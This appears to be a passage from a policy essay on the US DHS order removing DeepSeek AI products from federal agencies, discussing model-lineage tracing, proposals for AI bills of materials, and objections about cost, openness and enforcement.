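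ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the secretary issued the order on 24 July, but the public notice appeared only on 20 October. Agencies had 60 days from the date of issue to request exceptions, so that period ended in September, before software vendors could read the order in the Federal Register. Agencies may have received the order before it was published.

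DHS's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own service. The company stores data on servers in China, where the Chinese government can obtain it, and researchers found serious vulnerabilities in its iPhone app. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too. None of these problems would pass to a vendor that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own computers in Virginia, but DHS also gave reasons that could apply to that vendor. It warned that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities and, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, that they could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content.

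Applying the order to other companies' products requires good lineage records. A vendor may have built its tool on a merged model with an undeclared DeepSeek ancestor, or trained it on text that a DeepSeek model generated. It is unclear whether the phrase "DeepSeek implementations" covers the second case. Contractors had similar trouble with the first order under the same 2018 law, which was issued against the software company Acronis in 2025. The National Law Review wrote that they were left to guess what counted as prohibited "use", and advised them to make a reasonable inquiry. For an AI model, such an inquiry will often go no further than the model card.

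The House committees want to extend the restrictions to other Chinese models in government systems and federal contract work. They also propose an AI bill of materials and standards for identifying where models come from, so that agencies and companies can see which models their systems contain. Yeni Şafak reports that none of this has become law, and that the investigation did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak.

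A bill of materials would be useful even if Chinese models proved no riskier than others, because a serious flaw could be found in any base model. In *Andrew Lohn's Testimony Before House of Representatives Science, Space and Technology Subcommittees*, Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed that government organisations list their AI systems and the resources used to build them. He also proposed that Congress encourage those organisations to collect bills of materials for the software they buy.

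### Cost, openness and enforcement

In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 60 percent of publishers and 35 percent of downstream developers named mandatory use of the SPDX format for AI among the measures most likely to meet resistance. One publisher compared tracking every data source to trying "to count every grain of sand on a beach". Such requirements would burden a volunteer who releases a model in an evening, and publishers already cite lack of time as their main reason for leaving documentation incomplete.

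Ajibode and colleagues reply that software could record much of this information during training, as ordinary programming tools already do for libraries. A shorter list, giving the name, version and hash of each parent model, would take minutes to write and would be enough to find the products affected by a flaw in a base model. Downstream developers rank required disclosure of parent models and training dependencies among the three measures they consider most useful.

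Another objection is that rules for publishers could discourage people from releasing open models at all. The EU's exemption addresses this, but it leaves everyone who builds on a model to investigate it themselves. Lohn suggested instead that NIST or a national research resource provide trusted versions of common AI resources, and that the government fund the audits and clean-up that few people volunteer to do. Uren objects to a policy that only obstructs Chinese models. He thinks the committees' best idea is for the United States to develop good open-weight models of its own, because companies will otherwise keep choosing the Chinese ones.

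The hardest objection to answer is that a vendor can leave a model off the list, or may not know that it belongs there. One downstream developer told Ajibode and colleagues that, apart from disclosing parent models, the proposed measures matter little and are hard to enforce, and that security teams should be able to audit a model without such details. Few teams do such audits, however. A government or a large company can make an accurate list a condition of purchase and check a sample of products by comparing their outputs with those of suspected parent models. At the accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues report, this check would miss 10 to 20 percent of derived models and sometimes wrongly flag an honest vendor's product, so it could justify further questions but not a penalty.
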